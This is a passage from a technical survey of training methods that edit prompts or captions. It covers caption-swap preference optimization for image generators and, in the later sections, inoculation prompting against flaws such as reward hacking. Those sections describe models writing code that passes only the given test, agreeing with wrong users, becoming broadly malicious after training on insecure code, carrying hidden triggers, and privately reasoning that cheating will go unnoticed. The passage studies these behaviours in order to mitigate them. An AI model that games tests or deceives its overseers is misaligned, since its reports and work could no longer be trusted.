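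$$\Delta(x,y) \approx -w\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t, x, t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(y_t, x, t)\|^2\,\big]$$

where ε_ref is the reference model's prediction, w is a positive weight, and the average runs over steps and noise. Diffusion-DPO normally compares two pictures under one caption.

### Keeping the picture and falsifying the caption

Xian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, compare two captions for one picture. Their method, Text Preference Optimization, starts from a dataset of good pictures with accurate captions. A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) changes one element of each caption, and the true caption becomes the winning context and the false one the losing context. There are four kinds of edit:

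| Kind of edit | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Which objects appear, and how many | "three trees" becomes "five trees" |
| Attributes | Material, texture or style | "a wooden boat" becomes "a metal boat" |
| Spatial layout | Position, pose or movement | "inside" becomes "outside" |
| Setting | Background, weather, lighting or time | "at noon" becomes "at dusk" |

The instructions call for caption edits that are hard to spot in a picture, and rule out colour changes as too easy. This should stop a reward model from passing by checking only the topic, the shortcut described in the previous section. But the language model gets only the caption, not the picture, so its edit can be true by accident. If it adds "under scattered clouds" to a caption that doesn't mention the sky, the new caption may still describe the picture correctly.

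To derive the loss, Xian and colleagues reverse the usual roles and treat the caption as the response to the picture. DPO's expression for the reward is then

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid y)} + \beta \log Z(y)$$

An image generator gives the probability of a picture given a caption, p(y|x), so they use Bayes' rule to turn one into the other. They assume that training doesn't change how common each caption is, which gives

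$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid y)} = \Delta(x,y) - \log \frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Now let x be the true caption and x′ the false one. The terms that depend only on the picture cancel, which leaves the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(x,y) - \Delta(x',y)]\big)\big]$$

This loss has the same form as the earlier losses that compare one answer under two prompts, but it has no leftover normalising term because the policy in this derivation chooses a caption for a picture. The drawback is that the penalty for drifting from the reference model then applies to the choice of caption and no longer keeps the pictures close to those of the reference model.

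### A better captioner that draws the picture less often

As in ordinary DPO, the loss depends only on a gap, so any factor that multiplies the picture's probability under both captions cancels out. Suppose training halves a picture's probability under the true caption, from 0.10 to 0.05, and cuts it from 0.05 to 0.005 under the false one. (Real pictures have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, even though the picture has become less likely under its true caption. The loss would also be 0.18 if the probabilities had become 0.20 and 0.02, or one in a million and one in ten million.

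The model has become a better captioner. If the two captions are equally common, the probability that the true one is correct given the picture rose from 67% before training to 91% afterwards. But the model is now half as likely to generate that picture when a user enters the true caption.

This may help explain why picture quality declined after several hundred steps when Xian and colleagues trained directly with this loss. They blame instability caused by the push against the false caption, so they clamp the error under that caption. Once this error exceeds the reference model's by a set amount, raising it further doesn't reduce the loss. If a similar limit in the example counted only the first halving of the probability under the false caption, the change would bring no benefit, because the loss would stay at 0.69.

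The common factor is probably not the whole explanation. Xian and colleagues also needed the clamp in a version built on Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which scores each caption separately and does distinguish 0.05 and 0.005 from 0.20 and 0.02. Tracking the prediction error under the true caption would show how much damage the common factor does, but they report only the gap between the two errors, which, like the loss, doesn't reflect a change common to both.

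In *Aligning Text to Image in Diffusion Models is Easier Than You Think*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025) contrast each picture's own caption with the captions of other pictures. They found training unstable when they used the raw error as a score, because it has no upper bound, so they replaced it with e to the power of minus the error, which always lies between 0 and 1. This change also penalizes the model when both errors grow together. For example, with errors of 0.5 for a true caption and 1.0 for a false one, the loss is 0.58, and adding 1 to both errors raises it to 0.65. With raw errors, the loss would not change.

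### Do false captions beat false pictures?

Xian and colleagues first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022, on a large set of captioned pictures that a stronger generator had made. They then trained it further on either caption pairs or picture pairs. For the picture pairs, the fine-tuned model generated a losing picture from each false caption, so both approaches used the same edits. The table shows how often each model's picture scored higher than the original model's on PartiPrompts, a set of about 1,600 prompts. CLIP measures how well a picture matches its text, while the other three scores come from models that predict human preferences.

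| Training | PickScore | CLIP | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 69.1% | 52.4% | 63.3% | 73.8% |
| Then Diffusion-DPO on picture pairs | 71.1% | 54.1% | 49.9% | 64.9% |
| Then DPO on caption pairs | 74.6% | 57.3% | 70.2% | 78.8% |
| Then KTO on picture pairs | 73.5% | 52.6% | 63.7% | 71.6% |
| Then KTO on caption pairs | 73.6% | 57.3% | 70.6% | 77.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain over the original model on PickScore and ImageReward. On CLIP, caption pairs contribute more than fine-tuning does, as expected if they mainly teach the model to use the text. The picture pairs were at a disadvantage because a weaker generator drew the losing pictures, so they differed from the winners in style as well as content. Using a newer generator for the losing pictures brought Diffusion-DPO's HPSv2 win rate back up to 64.1%, but its CLIP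 win rate fell to 48.7%. Caption pairs avoid this problem because both sides contain the same picture.

Xian and colleagues also compared their method with models trained on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people chose between two pictures. They trained their own model on only the winning pictures and their captions. Across two sets of prompts and four scores, the DPO version of their method beat Diffusion-DPO in seven of eight comparisons. On PartiPrompts, for example, its ImageReward win rate was 67.8%, compared with 62.2% for Diffusion-DPO.

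However, supervised fine-tuning on the winning pictures reached 71.4% on the same test. It also beat the caption method on HPSv2, by 85.7% to 69.9%, and had higher HPSv2 and ImageReward win rates on the other set of prompts. The caption method was better on CLIP in both sets. The figures for rival methods come from another paper, so small differences may not be meaningful. The caption method also still benefits from human judgement here, because people picked the winning pictures.

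It is less clear which edits help. Removing content edits lowered the DPO version's CLIP win rate from 57.3% to 55.6%. Removing spatial edits raised its PickScore win rate from 74.6% to 76.4% and the KTO version's HPSv2 win rate from 70.6% to 72.8%, but slightly lowered both versions' CLIP win rates. With 1,600 prompts, chance alone can move a win rate by about a percentage point, so these increases are weak evidence that spatial edits do harm.

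Xian and colleagues point out that "left" and "right" are ambiguous when the viewpoint is unclear, so an edited caption may not be clearly false. They also kept the text encoder frozen, which may limit how well the model separates similar captions. If the encoder gives "a boat left of a pier" and "a boat right of a pier" nearly the same vectors, the network has little information for telling them apart. None of their tests directly measures whether the model draws the right number of objects or puts them in the right place.

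### Giving each picture its own caption

Saeidi, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models*, keep both the preferred and the rejected picture but give them different captions. They argue that one prompt is a poor context for both, because it describes the rejected picture less well and so doesn't help the network predict that picture's noise. If y_w and y_l are the two pictures and x_w and x_l their captions, the loss is

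$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(x_w,y_w) - \Delta(x_l,y_l)]\big)\big]$$

There are three variants. Suppose a user asked for "a harbour with three boats", and people preferred a picture with three boats to one with two. The captions might then be:

| Method | Caption for the preferred picture | Caption for the rejected picture |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | A harbour with three boats | A harbour with three boats |
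| Captioning (DCPO-c) | A calm harbour with three white boats | A harbour with two boats under a grey sky |
| Perturbation (DCPO-p) | A harbour with three boats | Three vessels in a port |
| Hybrid (DCPO-h) | A calm harbour with three white boats | Two boats in a port beneath grey clouds |

In the captioning variant, a model that can read images describes each picture, using the user's prompt as a guide. The perturbation variant keeps the prompt for the preferred picture and rewords it for the rejected one. The hybrid variant captions both pictures and then rewords the rejected picture's caption. DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, does the rewording at three strengths that differ in how many words change. Many of its outputs keep most of the meaning, so these edits are much milder than the false captions of Xian and colleagues.

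Saeidi and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, also from 2022, on about 17,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic. The last three columns show results on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check pictures for six things, including the number of objects and their relative positions.

| Training | PickScore | GenEval average | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.30 | 0.478 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
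| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.35 | 0.480 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.36 | 0.486 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Captioning, with LLaVA | 20.46 | 0.497 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Perturbation | 20.28 | 0.491 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Hybrid, with LLaVA | 20.57 | 0.510 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The hybrid has the best average, and nearly all of its net gain over the untrained model comes from counting. Position scores fell under every kind of training. Separate captions can't be the only cause, since Diffusion-DPO uses a single prompt and its score fell to 0.04. Position scores were very low before training, so the differences amount to only a few pictures in a hundred.

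Better captions account for part of the improvement. When Saeidi and colleagues used LLaVA's caption of the preferred picture for both pictures in Diffusion-DPO, the GenEval average rose from 0.486 to 0.496 and PickScore from 20.36 to 20.40. These gains are about two fifths of the hybrid's lead on GenEval but only a fifth on PickScore.

### Penalising a picture under its own description

The captioning variant makes the two-boat picture less likely when someone asks for two boats. This makes sense if people rejected the picture because it was blurry or badly composed, since the model learns to avoid those flaws in pictures of two boats. But if they rejected it only because a boat was missing, training penalises a picture that matches its new caption perfectly. Diffusion-DPO would have used the same picture to teach the model what "three boats" means.

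Separate captions should therefore teach the model more about looks and less about matching the text. A comparison of the hybrid with Diffusion-DPO suggests this. GPT-4o preferred the hybrid's pictures 58% of the time overall and 66% of the time for visual appeal. It also judged which picture fitted the text better, but Saeidi and colleagues don't claim that the hybrid won on that question.

Their captioning experiments also suggest that the benefit doesn't come from describing the rejected picture accurately. They prompted LLaVA for captions in two ways and used CLIP to measure how well each caption fitted its picture.

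| Text | Fit to the preferred picture | Fit to the rejected picture |
|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Caption written with the prompt as a guide | 30.9 | 26.5 |
| Caption written from the picture alone | 29.0 | 28.3 |

Captions written from the picture alone describe the rejected pictures most accurately, but training on them generally gave worse results. Saeidi and colleagues attribute this to the captions straying too far from what users write. The captions were also only about half as long, so their accuracy may not have caused the worse results, but it wasn't enough to prevent them.

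In another test, the rejected picture got a reworded caption of the preferred picture instead of a description of its own. GenEval averages ranged from 0.501 to 0.511 across the three strengths of rewording, compared with 0.499 to 0.510 for the normal hybrid. PickScore was also about the same. This version is close to Diffusion-DPO with better captions, except that the rejected picture's caption is worded differently. Perhaps the different wording keeps the penalty from applying directly to the caption the model should follow. But rewording users' own prompts left PickScore slightly below that of the untrained model, so different wording alone doesn't explain the gain.

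The paper's Appendix B doesn't establish what rewritten captions teach the generator. It doesn't account for the leftover normalising terms, and it shows equivalence with DPO only when the captions are identical. The appendix starts from the joint probability of picture and caption, as Bansal and colleagues did for text, but the generator has no caption probabilities to adjust, so the correction that made their approach work is missing.

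The appendix's formal argument for accurate captions contains a sign error. The argument is that they help by increasing a margin M, which is the preferred picture's error relative to the reference model minus the rejected picture's. But the loss is −log σ(−kM) for a positive k, so it falls as M decreases. With k = 1, the loss is 2.13 at M = 2 and 0.13 at M = −2. The sign error doesn't affect the experiments, but it invalidates the formal argument for describing the rejected picture correctly.

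### The same picture as a success

Hindsight relabeling would instead use the two-boat picture as a good example of "two boats". Iterative Prompt Relabeling, from a 2023 paper by Chen, Ge and colleagues, does this. The paper shares the title *Learning from Mistakes* with the work on reasoning discussed earlier but is unrelated to it. An object detector examines each picture the model generates. If the number of objects is right but their arrangement is wrong, the method rewrites the prompt to state the actual arrangement. If the number is wrong, the new prompt lists what the picture contains, such as "2 cats and 1 dog". The model then trains on correct pictures at full weight and relabeled ones at half weight, and the cycle repeats.

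On prompts about spatial relations, Stable Diffusion 2 drew 18.8% of pictures correctly before training. It reached 21.5% when detector feedback only set the weights, 25.8% when one round of relabeling was added, and 28.5% with repeated rounds. For the larger SDXL model, the figures were 27.0%, 29.8%, 30.0% and 31.3%, so one round of relabeling added almost nothing. The same detector wrote the labels and scored the tests, which probably inflates the method's scores. *Learning from Mistakes* acknowledges that the trained SDXL model's pictures lost some detail.

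The two methods may be consistent even though one treats a correctly described picture as a success and the other treats it as a failure. The detector rejects pictures only for their contents, so a new caption can fully fix the problem. People also reject pictures for being ugly, which a caption that only lists the contents can't fix. The detector also avoids ambiguity about "left" and "right" because it determines both from the objects' positions in the frame.

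### Correcting the instructions for photo edits

Models that edit pictures have a similar problem with their training data. Each example contains an original picture, an instruction such as "add a dog", and an edited picture, usually made by another generator. That generator often fails to follow the instruction or changes something else, such as the background. A model trained on these examples learns to make changes that nobody asked for.

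*SuperEdit* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to compare the original and edited pictures and rewrite the instruction to describe what changed. To make the descriptions complete, the prompt covers overall layout, individual objects, fine details and style. As an editing model removes noise, it settles layout early, objects midway and details late, while style can change throughout.

GPT-4o then makes false instructions by changing one attribute of the corrected one, such as a number, a position or an object. As in Text Preference Optimization, the picture stays the same, but the loss is different:

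$$\mathcal{L} = e_{\text{true}} + \lambda \max(e_{\text{true}} - e_{\text{false}} + m,\, 0)$$

Here e_true and e_false are the noise-prediction errors under the true and the false instruction, λ is a weight and m is a margin. If both errors rise by the same amount, the second part of the loss doesn't change, but the first part increases. The push against the false instruction stops once e_false exceeds e_true by m, so training can't reduce the loss indefinitely by making predictions under the false instruction worse.

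Li and colleagues measured the two steps separately on Real-Edit, a benchmark of edits to real photographs that GPT-4o scores.

| Training instructions | Followed the instruction | Preserved the rest | Good quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 41% | 53% | 61% |
| Corrected | 62% | 75% | 65% |
| Corrected, plus false ones | 67% | 77% | 65% |

Correcting the instructions accounts for most of the improvement. Some of that gain may reflect a weak starting point, because InstructPix2Pix, an older model with the same design, followed 52% of instructions. Adding the false instructions raises instruction-following by another 5 percentage points, as intended.

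GPT-4o both wrote the instructions and scored the results, so the ratings by 15 people are a useful check. They rated *SuperEdit* about the same as SmartEdit, a much larger model, for following instructions (3.18 against 3.09 out of 5), but much higher for preserving the rest of the picture (3.86 against 3.06) and for quality (3.37 against 2.63). Accurate instructions are a plausible reason for these larger leads, because a model trained on examples that describe every change is less likely to add changes that weren't requested.

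### Testing caption edits on newer generators

The main experiments on Text Preference Optimization used only Stable Diffusion 1.5, and those on Dual Caption Preference Optimization used only Stable Diffusion 2.1. Saeidi and colleagues leave SDXL to future work. Newer generators follow captions much better from the start, so they may learn less from caption edits.

Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, test a related method on four generators, including SANA and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, both from 2024. They randomly delete 40% to 70% of a caption's tokens. The reference model then predicts the noise twice, once with the full caption and once with the shortened one. The model in training always gets the full caption, and learns to make predictions close to the first and far from the second.

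Call the two reference predictions a and b, and the new model's prediction p. If all three were for the same noisy picture, the difference in squared errors that training reduces would be

$$\|a - p\|^2 - \|b - p\|^2 = -2\,p \cdot (a - b) + \text{constant}$$

Training would then move p in the direction from b to a, which exaggerates whatever difference the deleted words made. The actual method uses separate noisy pictures for the two terms, so this is only approximately true.

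| Generator | GenEval before | GenEval after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.425 | 0.505 | 0.080 |
| SDXL | 0.523 | 0.605 | 0.082 |
| SANA | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.045 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.026 |

The method helped every generator, but it helped the two newest least. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, randomly deleting words from captions scored 0.505, compared with 0.485 for captions that a language model had deliberately worsened. That would be surprising for Text Preference Optimization, because a caption with missing words is often still true of the picture and would make a poor losing context. Here the model never trains under the damaged caption, so the caption only has to lead the reference model to a worse prediction, which it can do even if it is still true.

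The generated pictures became somewhat less realistic. Kim and colleagues measured this with FID, a statistical distance between generated pictures and real photographs. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, FID rose from 13.1 to 16.4 with their method and to 18.0 with Diffusion-DPO. They attribute part of the increase to training pictures that differ from the photographs used in the test.

Lee and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 3. They froze the generator and trained fewer than a million added parameters to tell a picture's own caption from those of other pictures. The average GenEval score rose only from 0.68 to 0.70, but scores for individual skills changed much more. Position rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and giving the right colour to the right object rose from 0.55 to 0.68, while counting fell from 0.56 to 0.29. The model could succeed in training without learning to count, because captions of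 unrelated pictures seldom differ only in a number. But that doesn't explain why position improved while counting got worse, since such captions seldom differ only in position either.

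## Why would anyone edit a prompt to ask for the flaw?

In the methods described so far, the developer wants what the model learns under the edited context to carry over to the original request. Sometimes the developer wants only part of it to carry over, because a response is useful but has a flaw the model shouldn't copy. Suppose a prompt asks for a function that adds up a list of numbers, and gives one test in which the list 1, 2, 3 must produce 6. A function that always returns 6 passes the test. A model trained on many such answers learns both to write Python and to cheat on tests.

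Removing or repairing the bad answers would solve this, but someone has to find them first. Inoculation prompting instead adds a request for the cheat to the training prompts and drops it at test time, in the hope that the model has learned the Python but not the cheating. In October 2025, two groups published tests of this idea in papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*, one by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues and the other by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues.

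### Four flaws and the sentences that ask for them

Wichers and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on data that teach both a skill and a flaw. They added one sentence to the user's message in every training example and left it out of the tests. The table shows one such sentence for each task.

| Training data | Flaw | Sentence added in training |
|---|---|---|
| Python problems, answered by returning the value one test expects | Code that works only for that test | "Your code should only work on the provided test case", and fail otherwise |
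| Restaurant reviews with scores, where only reviews that mention ambiance score high | Scoring by the mention of ambiance | Reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others |
| Problems on greatest common divisors, where the user proposes a correct answer | Agreeing with users who are wrong | "Behave as if the above solution is correct." |
| Persuasive but abusive replies to Reddit posts | Abuse | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" |

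When every training answer in the coding task was a cheat, two of the four sentences still produced a model that solved more problems properly than it had before training. The model, Qwen-2-7B, had not previously been trained to follow instructions, so it could learn from the cheats how to format an answer and write valid code. When half of the answers were honest, all four sentences improved on the model's original performance. They also worked better than leaving the training prompts alone and asking for a general solution at test time.

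The best sentence in the review task recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading scores. In the divisor task, most sentences asserting that the user was right made the model agree less often with wrong answers but slightly reduced its accuracy. Four of five sentences reduced harassment in the Reddit task.

Changing the prompt between training and testing might have such effects regardless of its content. Wichers and colleagues therefore also tried unrelated sentences, such as an instruction not to write code in C# or a statement that reviews in a "shoe size" category score higher. These did much worse than sentences describing the real flaw.

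*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) repeated some of the tasks on three newer models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning on cheating code, the models cheated on 87% to 99% of new problems. A variant of inoculation prompting cut this to 5% to 6%, though it also mixes in clean examples, which probably account for part of the drop. The other tasks gave weaker results. One model's rate of agreeing with wrong answers fell from 30% to 18% and another's stayed at 15%, while harassment fell in two models and rose in the third.

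Most real datasets contain far more good answers than bad ones, so the added sentence will often ask for a flaw that the answer doesn't have. Wichers and colleagues found that models trained on clean data with the sentence performed about as well on their tasks as models trained without it, although in the Reddit task the models trained with it became worse at following instructions in general.

### Learning capitals without learning Spanish

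Tan and colleagues put the sentence in the system prompt, a message that precedes the user's. In their simplest test, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers to arithmetic problems that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Without an edit, the model carried both habits over to unrelated questions. When they added "You always speak in Spanish." to the training prompts, the model still answered in English, often in capitals. When they added a sentence about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish in ordinary letters.

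The separation wasn't perfect. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its tendency to use capitals. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered in capitalised English 35% of the time when its system prompt called it a helpful assistant. Adding an instruction to be concise, which has nothing to do with language or capitals, raised that to 75%.

Their more worrying case is emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may become hostile towards people. Tan and colleagues produced this effect by training models on insecure code, on answers that exploit flaws in the scoring, and even on odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant." to the training prompts greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour in all three cases.

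The models still wrote insecure code without that sentence. The sentence describes malice in general and doesn't mention code, so it accounts for the broad trait better than for the narrow one. Wording also mattered in two longer prompts about a model that writes code. One stated that the code often has a subtle error and prevented broad misalignment, while a nearly identical prompt without that statement did not.

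Inoculation doesn't erase the flaw. A test prompt such as "You are evil" brings back the misbehaviour. Tan and colleagues found the same after training a model on data in which users say they need insecure code for teaching. The model appeared well behaved, but it gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the system prompt was "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". The same prompt had no such effect on the original model. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation also made the model more likely to produce the flaw on request.

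### How much is left to learn

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each training response, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If a cheating answer has probability 0.01 under the ordinary prompt, its loss is 4.6. If adding a sentence that asks for cheating raises the probability to 0.6, the loss is 0.5 before training starts. Tan and colleagues suggest that the answer is then less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior across all prompts.

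Wichers and colleagues turn this into an equation. Let T(x) be how strongly the starting model shows a trait under the original request x, and T(x′) the same for the edited prompt x′. Training under x′ moves the trait to the level in the data, T*. If a share k of that movement carries over to the original request, then

$$T_{\text{after}}(x) - T(x) = k\,\big[\,T^* - T(x')\,\big]$$

The equation doesn't specify how to measure T, but log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are a convenient choice. Suppose 95% of the training answers cheat, and the starting model cheats 1% of the time under the original request. Without the edit, training has to raise the log-odds from −4.6 to 2.9, a rise of 7.5. If the added sentence already makes the model cheat 60% of the time, the log-odds start at 0.4 and have to rise by only 2.5. Even if that whole rise carries over to ordinary requests (k = 1), the model ends up cheating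 on 11% of them instead of 95%.

If a sentence made the starting model cheat 95% of the time, the model would have nothing to learn, and its cheating rate under the original request would stay at 1%. A sentence that elicits more cheating than the data contain should even push that rate below 1%.

The same equation applies to skills, so a prompt can also keep the model from learning something the developer wants. Wichers and colleagues showed this by training GPT-4.1 mini on answers with two traits, one wanted and one not. When the answers were playful and brief, asking for brevity during training let the model learn to be playful without becoming brief. But when the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness stopped the model from learning either trait. Playful answers tend to be warm, so the request for playfulness accounted for the empathy too.

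### The same idea as a reward

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, express this as "explaining away" part of a reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rests on the fact that a policy's probabilities, compared with those of the reference model, imply a reward. If q(y|x) is how often answer y appears in the training data for request x, the data imply the reward

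$$r_{\text{observed}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

plus a term that depends only on the context. Training on the same answers under x′ replaces the denominator with π_ref(y|x′). The reward that remains to be learned, again apart from a context term, is therefore

$$r_{\text{left}}(x,y) = r_{\text{observed}}(x,y) - \beta A(y), \qquad A(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x') - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

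Here A(y) is how much the added sentence raises the log-probability of answer y. For the cheating answer with β = 1, the observed reward is log(0.95/0.01), or 4.6. The sentence accounts for log(0.6/0.01), or 4.1, which leaves 0.5. The honest answer becomes less likely under the edited prompt, so its reward rises from −3.0 to −2.1. The gap between the two answers shrinks from 7.5 to 2.5, as in the log-odds calculation.

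For preference pairs, Bhalla and colleagues add the gains to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) + \lambda (A_w - A_l)\big)\big]$$

As before, Δ_w and Δ_l are the log-ratios of policy to reference model for the winner and the loser, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a judge preferred the cheating answer to the honest one, and the gains are A_w = 4.1 and A_l = −0.9, a difference of 5. With λ = 0.1, the loss at the start of training is 0.47 instead of 0.69, and the push towards the cheating answer is about a quarter weaker. With λ = 1, the push is about 75 times weaker.

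The log-ratios in this formula use the original request. The added sentence enters only through the frozen model's probabilities, so the policy never trains on the edited prompt. Adding the sentence to an ordinary DPO prompt would have a different effect. Both the policy and the reference model would be conditioned on it, so their log-ratios would start at 0 and the loss would start at the usual 0.69. DPO would then push the policy, with its full initial strength, to make the cheating answer more likely than the sentence had already made it.

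Bhalla and colleagues got mixed results with inoculation prompting. It substantially reduced traits they had planted in 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B, such as overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. They also studied a widely used preference dataset that already made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement on this flaw, and they dropped the method from the experiment. Subtracting a score for the unwanted trait directly from the reward worked better.

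### Choosing the sentence

If the explanation above is right, a developer can pick a sentence without training a model for each candidate, by trying the candidates on the starting model and keeping the one that elicits the flaw most often. Wichers and colleagues tested this rule by comparing how strongly each sentence elicited the flaw with how well it prevented the model from learning it. The correlation was 0.90 for restaurant reviews, 0.69 for Reddit replies, and 0.57 for both the divisor task and coding with Mixtral, a model trained to follow instructions.

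The rule works better for rejecting bad sentences than for finding the best one. In the divisor task, every sentence that failed to elicit extra agreement also failed to inoculate, but so did three that elicited a lot of agreement. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in the sentence shown in the table made it much less effective. Sentences that asked for praise made the model praise users less, but it still agreed with their mistakes.

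Coding with Qwen-2 is harder for the theory to explain, because none of the sentences made the untrained model cheat, yet some inoculated well. A sentence may raise the probability of a cheating answer from one in a million to one in a thousand without producing a single cheat in a small test, and by the formula that increase would still explain away a good part of the reward. The model may also have learned to obey the sentence early in training, after which the sentence accounted for the rest of the data. Tracking the log-probability of the cheating answers under both prompts would help decide between these explanations.

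A stronger test of the mechanism keeps a prompt's words the same but changes what the model has learned to associate with them. Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when its system prompt was "You are Alice." and Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They then trained it further on German answers. When the prompts in this second round called the model a helpful assistant, it began to speak German as Bob too. When they called it Alice, it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first round of training, the Alice prompt did not stop German from spreading. So the prompt worked because the model had already learned to speak German as Alice. In a similar experiment with capital letters, however, Alice's name had only a weak effect.

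A prompt's effect can depend more on the words it mentions than on what it means. A model can become fond of owls by training on number lists written by a model that loves owls. Tan and colleagues blocked this with a prompt about loving owls and with one about hating them, but not with one about loving birds. They suspect that training makes the word "owl" more prominent in the model, and that mentioning the word in the prompt is enough to account for this.

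The developer also has to know the flaw in advance, though a vague description can be enough. To protect a model against a hidden trigger phrase in the training data, Tan and colleagues used a prompt saying that the assistant is evil only when the user's message contains an unusual token. The prompt worked without naming the phrase or marking which examples contained it. But the forum post *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports a case where the only successful prompt borrowed heavily from the instructions used to generate the bad data, which a developer who inherits a dataset will rarely have.

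Training for more passes through the data also weakened the protection in some cases, according to Anthropic's summary of the work by Wichers and colleagues. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the added sentence.

### Would any fixed sentence do?

If every training example begins with the same sentence, a model may also learn to show the trained behaviour only when that sentence is present, whatever the sentence means. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, looked for this effect in seven inoculation experiments. They conclude that it accounts for part of the benefit that researchers attribute to asking for the flaw. They couldn't determine how much, and the amount seems to depend strongly on the experiment.

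In Wichers and colleagues' equation, this effect is a low k. The table shows how often the model cheats under the original request after training. It extends the cheating example, in which the model initially cheats 1% of the time and 95% of the training answers cheat.

| Prompt in training | Everything carries over (k = 1) | 60% carries over (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 95% | 95% |
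| With an unrelated sentence | 95% | 48% |
| With a sentence that elicits 60% cheating | 11% | 4% |

In the right-hand column, the unrelated sentence alone produces 47 of the 91 percentage points in the drop between the first and last rows. Someone who compared only those two rows would attribute the entire drop to the request for cheating.

A low k also limits gains in the skill. Suppose training should raise some wanted behaviour from 50% to 90%, and the added sentence is unrelated to it. With k = 0.6, the behaviour reaches only 79% under the original request. Riché and Warncke tried to prevent this by rephrasing the sentence from example to example, so that the model couldn't rely on fixed wording. This sometimes restored the wanted trait, but it often made inoculation much less effective at suppressing the unwanted one. This trade-off fits the table, where raising k from 0.6 to 1 increases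 the skill from 79% to 90% and cheating from 4% to 11%.

Fixed wording can't be the whole explanation. Wichers and colleagues also tried unrelated sentences, which were just as fixed as the others but did much worse. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, and the models kept writing it under ordinary prompts, while most of the broad misalignment disappeared. If the models had tied everything they learned to the fixed prompt, the insecure code should have disappeared too.

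Wichers and colleagues measured k in their experiments with playful and brief answers, and found it close to 1 across 32 combinations of traits and prompts. But their training prompts differed from the test prompts by a single word, so the model had little to tell them apart by. A long inoculation prompt that is removed entirely at test time could well have a lower k.

### When the model writes its own answers

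Both October papers used fixed sets of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, and the prompt affects which answers it writes. This creates a problem for inoculation. Suppose a coding task is so hard that only cheating earns a reward. If the model cheats 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has an 8% chance of containing a cheat, so training rarely reinforces cheating. If adding the inoculation sentence to the prompt raises the rate to 60%, nearly every group contains a cheat, so training reinforces cheating far more often, even though the model has less left to learn.

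One method is recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues proposed in 2025. As Africa and Holmes describe it, the model writes its answers under a prompt that warns against misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that allows it. For example, the model might write code after an instruction not to tailor it to the tests, then train on that code with an instruction that passing the tests is all that matters. The first prompt keeps cheating rare, and the second is meant to account for the cheating that still occurs. Anthropic reports that this can reduce reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

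Recontextualization creates the same mismatch as Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), the method that deletes failed constraints, because the model generates an answer under one prompt and trains on it under another. If the crucial token of a cheat has probability 0.01 under the first prompt and 0.6 under the second, the mixed importance ratio starts at 60. Clipping would then exclude that token from the update whenever the answer earned a positive advantage, so training would reinforce the rest of the answer but not the cheat. An algorithm that calculates both probabilities under the second prompt would start with a ratio of 1 and reinforce the cheat as well. It would then rely on the second prompt's permission to cheat to keep the model from cheating under other prompts.

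The permissive prompt may not explain everything in the answer. A model that cheats after being told not to might write in its reasoning that the rules forbid this but nobody will notice. A prompt that allows cheating doesn't explain that remark, so training on the answer could still teach the model to deceive people, which is worse than tailoring code to a test.

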